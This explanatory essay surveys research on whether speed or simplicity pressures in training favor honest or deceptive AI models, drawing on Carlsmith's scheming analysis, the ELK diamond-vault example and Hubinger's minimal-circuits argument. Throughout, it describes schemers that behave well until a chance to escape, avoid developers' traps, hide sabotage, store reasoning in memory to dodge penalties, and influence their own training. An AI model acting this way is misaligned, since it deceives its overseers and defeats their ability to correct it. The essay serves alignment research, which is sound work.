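If training selected for simple goals so strongly that a difference of a few dozen parameters mattered, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to their training. Carlsmith's example is a model that trains on collecting gold coins and ends up trying to maximize the amount of hydrogen. He is skeptical of such predictions. Goals related to training may be easier for a model to adopt, but that would also make the intended goal easier to adopt.

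### How much the extra reasoning costs

A schemer has to decide that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act. Carlsmith thinks the decision is probably easy, but the checking could be hard because developers might offer a model fake opportunities to escape, and a single mistake could expose it. He compares this to planning a coup in a country where the police monitor everyone and keep setting traps. A model that also tries to sabotage its developers' work needs still more reasoning to hide what it has done. It can avoid this extra reasoning by behaving well until a clear opportunity arrives.

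For a rough estimate, Carlsmith considers a network that takes fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to do well in training takes at least ten of them, and the model can't start on its task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation time. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. The share of time used is therefore 1,000 times the share of parameters saved, or 20 million times with the pointer estimate.

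Comparing shares in this way implies a very high exchange rate between steps and bits. In a network with a trillion parameters and 10,000 steps, valuing 1% of the parameters as much as 1% of the steps makes one step worth 100 million parameters, or 1.6 billion bits at 16 bits each. That is about 16,000 times the ceiling in the invented example, so a search over all programs at this rate would choose the lookup table there.

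A network of fixed size has the same parameters and layers whether or not the model needs them, so using fewer is an advantage only if the model can do something better with the rest. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a second possibility, that training is biased toward short or fast programs even when they earn no more reward. Ordinary networks run every layer on every input, so they have no obvious built-in bias toward programs that could have finished sooner. In these networks, deceptive reasoning is probably a disadvantage only if it makes the model perform worse on the task.

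Losing 0.1% of the steps might barely affect accuracy. In the looped language models of Saunshi and colleagues, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the same relationship held here, losing one step in a thousand would reduce accuracy by only about one seven-hundredth as much as losing half of them. A network can also work in parallel, so it may lose no sequential steps if one part decides how to behave in training while others start on the task, although the decision still uses some of the network's width. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem with his estimate and invites others to make a more rigorous one.

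He thinks the extra reasoning is a bigger disadvantage for a schemer than its simpler goal is an advantage. Other things being equal, some pressure towards speed would then be enough to favor honest models. But he thinks both effects could easily be too small to matter. Stopping training a little earlier, or giving a model more room to write out its reasoning, might have a larger effect than either. He gives more weight to the observation that many different long-term goals could motivate scheming, while an honest model needs one of a much narrower set.

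The computation needed for a long chain of reasoning about future power may matter more early in training, when a model has few useful abilities and the reasoning takes up a larger share of what it can do. The same may be true of the space needed to store a complicated goal. Carlsmith credits this point to Christiano and sees no clear reason why it should apply more to speed than to simplicity.

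## Whether the right balance can be found and kept

Hubinger began several of his arguments for speed priors with "there exists a speed prior such that". In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he calls the existence of such a prior "hardly comforting" if nobody knows how to find it. A developer would have to find a good exchange rate between bits and steps, and the resulting preference would have to hold inside a trained model that may remember and search on its own.

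### A model that knows more than its cameras show

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes a planned series of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A plan can lead to a reassuring video either because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with a camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

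People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters get all of those right. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator checks the points inside the vault for a diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. If the diamond is gone but the tampering is too good for a person to notice, the translator answers that the diamond is missing, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

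A penalty on description length could favor either the simulator or the translator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, but the length of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even "a person in the room" may take several layers of definitions. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to how long these definitions could get, so the simulator would be shorter than the translator for a large enough predictor.

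They found a penalty on running time more promising. Their example assumes that people and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate probabilities for the rest. The simulator has to do this across the whole human network to answer a single question, while the translator can look up results that the predictor has already calculated. This advantage might last as AI systems grow, since a larger predictor calculates more results that the translator can reuse.

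But the translator also has more to read, since a single question might depend on a great many of the predictor's 10^13 variables. The simulator's work depends only on the human network, so if that network is easy to calculate with, the simulator eventually becomes faster. Some facts about the world are prohibitively hard to calculate, such as the contents of an encrypted message, but both reporters could fail on a question like that, which would give the translator no advantage. To favor the translator, the training questions would have to be slow to answer from the video and quick to answer from the predictor's variables, and people would still have to know the answers. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset of this kind.

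They also considered penalizing the reporter for any of the predictor's computation that it uses. This would favor the translator, which needs the computation only up to noon to say where the diamond is at noon, while the simulator needs the whole video because a later clue might reveal a theft. In their counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can tell. Once the camera is rigged, people will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe depends on what happens next. A reporter that stops as soon as it can establish either what people will believe or whether the diamond is safe will answer before the translator does, and its answer may be wrong.

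Comparing a reporter's answers across many inputs might make simulation slower. A simulator reports tampering when it is visible but not in a nearly identical case where it is hidden, and this inconsistency could look suspicious. To avoid it, the simulator would have to consider many other inputs, whereas true answers are consistent without extra work. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists and that a reporter could sometimes find it quickly, though they say this argument is far from conclusive.

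The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later ran a prize competition for new proposals. Some proposals aimed to detect a simulator using extra tasks that involve predicting people. *ELK prize results* points out that if a simulator is much simpler and faster than a translator, so is a scrambled version of the simulator that does badly on those tasks. The center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, keeps the example of the diamond and the cameras but proposes a different approach, looking for cases where the predictor reaches its usual prediction for an unusual reason.

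### Beating every alternative

A translator that is faster than the simulator can still lose to another reporter. Hubinger replies to the argument about running time that the translator's extra description length must save more running time than any other use of those bits would. In the table's invented example, the second reporter is a simulator that also stores shortcuts for common situations.

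| Reporter | Length | Steps per question | Bits per step at which it has the lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 50,000 bits | 2,000 | Below 22 |
| Simulator with shortcuts | 70,000 bits | 1,100 | 22 to 800 |
| Direct translator | 150,000 bits | 1,000 | 800 to about 10,200 |
| Lookup table of training answers | 10 million bits | 30 | Above about 10,200 |

The translator would have a lower total than the plain simulator at exchange rates above 100 bits per step. To have a lower total than the simulator with shortcuts, it would need a rate above 800, because the shortcuts save most of the time the translator saves and add only a fifth as much length. If a larger predictor made the translator ten times as long, the translator would never have the lowest total. The simulator with shortcuts would have it up to about 9,300 bits per step, and the lookup table would have it above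 that.

Hubinger says he has found many penalties that hurt the simulator more than the translator. None of them works without a simplicity prior, which brings back the problem of the translator's length. He therefore counts speed penalties among the partial solutions. His standard is strict because he wants a method that works however long the translator is. A developer needs the method to work for only one predictor, but would have trouble finding out how long that predictor's translator is.

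### What a developer can measure

Developers usually set the strength of a penalty by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best results on examples held out of training. This would locate the upper limit in the table, because once the exchange rate passes 10,200 bits per step, the lookup table replaces the translator and accuracy on held-out questions drops sharply. The developer could then return to a slightly lower rate, which would bring back the translator.

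With the longer translator, the same procedure would stop just below 9,300 and select the simulator with shortcuts. The simulator would be just as accurate on held-out examples, because the developer can score only questions whose answers people know. Held-out examples can therefore reveal memorization, but they can't distinguish a translator from a simulator, or an honest model from a deceptive one that is still behaving well. The procedure would lead the developer to a good rate if one existed, but the results would show no sign of a problem if there were no good rate.

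*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* is more optimistic about measurement. Its author expects the time needed to work out a fact again, compared with the space needed to store it, to be a general property of learned optimizers that researchers could study in models close to those of 2022. Researchers could choose the facts used in such experiments, so they would know which model had stored a fact and which had worked it out. Applying the result to a goal that nobody had identified would be difficult.

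The strength of the existing simplicity bias is also unknown. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about both what the word means and the sense in which training selects for it. A developer who adds a penalty per step sets only part of the exchange rate between steps and bits, because the rate also depends on how much training already penalizes each bit. If that existing penalty is twice what the developer believes, each step counts for half as much relative to a bit as the developer intended.

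### A balance with nothing to tune

Using circuit size seems to avoid the tuning problem, because the number of gates counts both stored information and computation, so nobody has to choose a weight between them. Hubinger considers this the best answer to the problem. He admits that it isn't clear why this balance would be right for honest reporting or for avoiding deceptive alignment, but he has no strong reason to think it would be wrong.

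In the invented comparison of honest and deceptive designs, the deceptive design was 9,900 bits shorter but took 1,000 more steps, and it is hard to tell which would be the smaller circuit. If each extra step takes one gate, the deceptive circuit needs 1,000 more gates for its extra reasoning. In a circuit of a million gates, specifying one gate takes about 44 bits, with 4 for its kind and 20 for each of its two inputs. If the honest circuit could store information that densely, its 9,900 extra bits would take about 225 gates, and it would be the smaller circuit. If it stored only one bit per gate, those bits would take 9,900 gates, and the deceptive circuit would be smaller.

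In this example, circuit size therefore implies an exchange rate somewhere between 1 and 44 bits per step, and the honest design is favored only above 9.9. If each step took ten gates, the range would be 10 to 440, and the honest design would be favored throughout. The balance can't be adjusted, but its effect depends on how efficiently circuits can store goals and carry out reasoning, which nobody has measured.

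In a comment on Carauleanu's post, Christiano described minimal circuits as just another, relatively extreme way to trade complexity against speed. A circuit also evaluates every gate on every input, so a procedure that a program would use on one input in a thousand counts in full toward the circuit's size.

Tuning would also still be needed in practice. Training data contain errors, and a circuit that fit the data perfectly would reproduce them. A developer who allowed some mismatches with the data would have to decide how many gates are worth adding to remove one. Small circuits are also hard to find, so a real training process would probably penalize something easier to adjust, such as the number or size of a network's parameters, and that penalty would need a weight too.

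### Adding steps only when the task needs them

The April 2022 post proposes a procedure that avoids choosing an exchange rate. The developer trains a network that can run for only a small number of steps. If it performs poorly, the developer allows slightly more steps and trains it again, repeating this until it performs well.

A deceptive optimizer has to do the same task as an honest one, but it must first work out that it should, so the honest one can finish slightly sooner. If both had time to finish, the simplicity bias in training would favor the deceptive design. But the post argues that with the smallest time budget that is enough for the task, only the honest design can finish.

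Suppose the honest design needs 10,000 steps and the deceptive one needs 11,000. A developer who starts with a limit of 8,000 steps and raises it by 500 at a time will stop at 10,000, where only the honest design fits. A developer who starts at 9,000 and raises the limit by 2,000 will go straight to 11,000, where both designs fit and training will select the deceptive one because it is simpler. The increases must therefore be smaller than the time that deceptive reasoning takes. If that reasoning takes only ten steps, or runs in parallel with work on the task, the developer may not be able to make the increases small enough.

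The procedure also assumes that training finds a solution as soon as the budget permits one. With a strong preference for stopping early, PonderNet failed to find a three-step solution to parity that would have beaten guessing. If training can't find the honest design until the budget reaches 12,000 steps, the budget will already be large enough for the deceptive design.

Success has to be measured on new examples, because a network with enough storage could otherwise pass after about 30 steps by memorizing the training set. Many tasks also have no definite point at which they are solved. In the looped language models, for example, each doubling of the steps brought a similar gain in accuracy, so a company would have a reason to keep adding steps. A model that no longer needed all of them would have steps left over for other reasoning.

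Even a tight budget limits only the maximum running time, so a model could use spare steps on easier inputs to plan. The proposal is still easier to carry out than choosing an exchange rate in advance, and developers could test it on small tasks where they know the running times of both designs.

### Paying for a conclusion once

The time penalty on deception assumes that a deceptive model has to work out, on every input, what training rewards. Hubinger objects that a model with memory could work it out once and store the result. The penalty would then apply only to looking it up.

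The deceptive model's length depends on where it keeps the result. If the result is in its parameters, the model contains descriptions of both the intended goal and its own, so it is no shorter than the honest model. The description of the intended goal takes up no space in the model if it is kept in an external memory that lasts from one training episode to the next. The April post acknowledges that with such a memory there may be no effective speed prior, because all of training becomes one long episode over which the model can spread its computation.

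Suppose the deceptive design spends its 1,000 extra steps only once in a million episodes, an average of a thousandth of a step per episode. If reading the stored conclusion takes no longer than the honest model takes to read its own goal, the minimum exchange rate that favors the honest design rises from 9.9 to 9.9 million bits per step. In that example, the lookup table was favored at rates above about 100,000, so no rate would favor the honest design over both alternatives. If reading the stored conclusion instead takes five steps longer, the minimum is about 2,000 bits per step, which still leaves a wide range of workable rates below 100,000.

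A commenter on the April post suggested penalizing thinking time within a long episode, measured per move for a chess program or per predicted word for a language model. A limit per move would prevent a model from doing all 1,000 steps at once. But a model with memory could do one step on each of 1,000 moves and save its progress, so the limit would slow the reasoning without penalizing it heavily.

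A program that stores a conclusion must still keep checking for a safe opportunity to act, because that check depends on the current input. This part of the time penalty would remain unless the check took very little time.

The April post recommends that developers avoid memory across episodes. That would limit what they could build, since a language-model agent that keeps notes between tasks has such a memory, though developers can at least read notes written in plain language. The author also expects that a deceptive model without this memory would try to store information outside itself or influence its own training to preserve its goal, because the prior would otherwise work against that goal.

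### A search inside the model

*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* raises a different problem. A model selected for speed in training might contain a learning procedure, and that procedure might find programs that aren't fast. Hubinger's argument has four steps.

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as classifying photographs according to a few labeled examples supplied with each task. Assume that the smallest circuit with a certain average score on the set works by learning. For each task, it searches for a program that fits and then runs it.
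2. Assume that, on at least one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive program.
3. Merge all the tasks into one, which starts by drawing one of the originals at random and never switches to another. A circuit gets the required score on the merged task exactly when it gets that score on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both.
4. The merged task is then a single task whose smallest circuit sometimes runs a deceptive program.

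The second assumption needs support, because deceptive reasoning takes time and the circuit is supposed to be as small as possible. Hubinger answers that the fastest search finds whatever is easiest to reach, which is probably a program with a short description. Levin's universal search, for example, takes about 2^L × t steps to find a program of L bits that runs for t steps. It would find a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps after about a billion steps of searching, but would need about 11 billion to find a 30-bit program that does the same job in ten steps.

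The second program runs 100 times faster but takes ten times as long to find. Unless the model will run the program at least 10 million times, it saves time overall by stopping at the first. If the 20-bit program is an optimizer with a very simple goal, and the other program's extra ten bits are part of the intended goal, pressure for speed on the whole model has selected the simple goal.

### Would the fastest model search at all?

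A commenter thought the first assumption was strange. People use machine learning to recognize photographs because they can't write a program that does it directly, but a direct program would be faster. Requiring the fastest circuit should remove the search for the same reason it removes deceptive reasoning, because building in the result is faster than working it out. The commenter suggested a program that identifies the task with a series of if-statements and then runs the best stored policy for it.

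Hubinger expects stored answers to beat a learning procedure only until there are enough tasks. If the procedure takes a million gates and each stored policy takes 100, storing policies takes more gates once there are more than 10,000 tasks. For a large enough set of bowl-shaped functions, for example, he would be surprised if any way of finding the lowest point were much faster than gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill. The commenter accepted that a complete table would lose, but still expected a collection of good rules of thumb to be faster than a general search.

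Each position is plausible for different tasks. In the maze example, one stored rule cut the sequences to consider from 59,049 to 1,024. A model selected for speed would therefore store many such rules where its tasks are predictable. Stored rules help less when each task comes with new examples to learn from. TabPFN-v2, the network that learned parity from 127 examples, shows that training can produce a network that learns new tasks as it runs. But its developers trained it for that purpose, and nobody has shown that it is close to the smallest network that could do it.

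Hubinger also cites work by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, who argued that networks can learn to learn without being given separate learning tasks. Another commenter objected that this work doesn't discuss models that search. Hubinger replied that a learning algorithm is a kind of search. That is reasonable under a broad definition of search, but it leaves open whether a learning algorithm would find programs with goals of their own.

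Another comment pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other behavior, and that it never uses the assumption that the circuit performs a search. The proof shows that some set of tasks has a smallest circuit that is deceptive on one of them if and only if some single task has a smallest circuit that is deceptive. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general than he had presented it. The part about searching is meant to make the assumptions believable. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case for those assumptions, and the April post's author wasn't fully convinced by it.

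Carauleanu lists two ways the argument could fail. First, learning might never be the fastest method, perhaps because a compressed table can be short enough to compete. Second, a penalty on total time also covers the programs that the inner search finds, so training would push those towards speed too. In the universal search example, running the 20-bit program takes 1,000 steps out of about a billion, so the penalty would barely affect that program unless the model ran it many times after each search.

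The April post raises a related difficulty for its own argument. If an optimizer could find a faster optimizer, which could find a still faster one, the burden of working things out might keep falling relative to that of storing them, and the balance between the two would never settle. Its author doubts that this happens and knows of no example in nature or in human development. It is unclear why the inner optimizer could find a strategy that the outer one couldn't have found with a little more search, or what would make the outer one hand over to it.

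### Passing the preference on

Getting an inner search to use the same standard as the outer one is a problem that Hubinger calls "forwarding the guarantee" and leaves open. To see what a solution might require, suppose that no gate in a circuit may send its output to more than one place. Parts of the circuit that produce different outputs then can't share any work, so the smallest circuit overall must contain the smallest possible circuit for each output.

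The rule makes many useful circuits much larger. For example, the prefix-sum task on 20 bits asks for the parity of the first two bits, the first three, and so on. A circuit that uses each answer to compute the next needs one gate per answer, or 19 in total. Without sharing, the circuit has to start again for every answer, which takes 1 + 2 + … + 19, or 190 gates. On 1,000 bits, the totals are 999 gates with sharing and 499,500 without. A developer who imposed such a rule would probably lose to one who didn't.

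Hubinger's main defense of speed priors is that simplicity priors may have the same problem. The simplest search procedure doesn't have to measure simplicity the way the original prior did. For example, a search that ran programs one at a time in order of length would get stuck on the first one that never stopped. Running many programs in parallel easily fixes this, but then a longer program that finishes quickly can beat a shorter one that takes a long time.

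Universal search works this way, and it tends to find the program with the lowest sum of length and the logarithm of running time. A model that searched like this would select the programs inside it roughly by their Levin complexity, whether its developers had selected the model itself for speed or for simplicity. The deceptive design in the earlier comparison has a much lower Levin complexity than the honest one.
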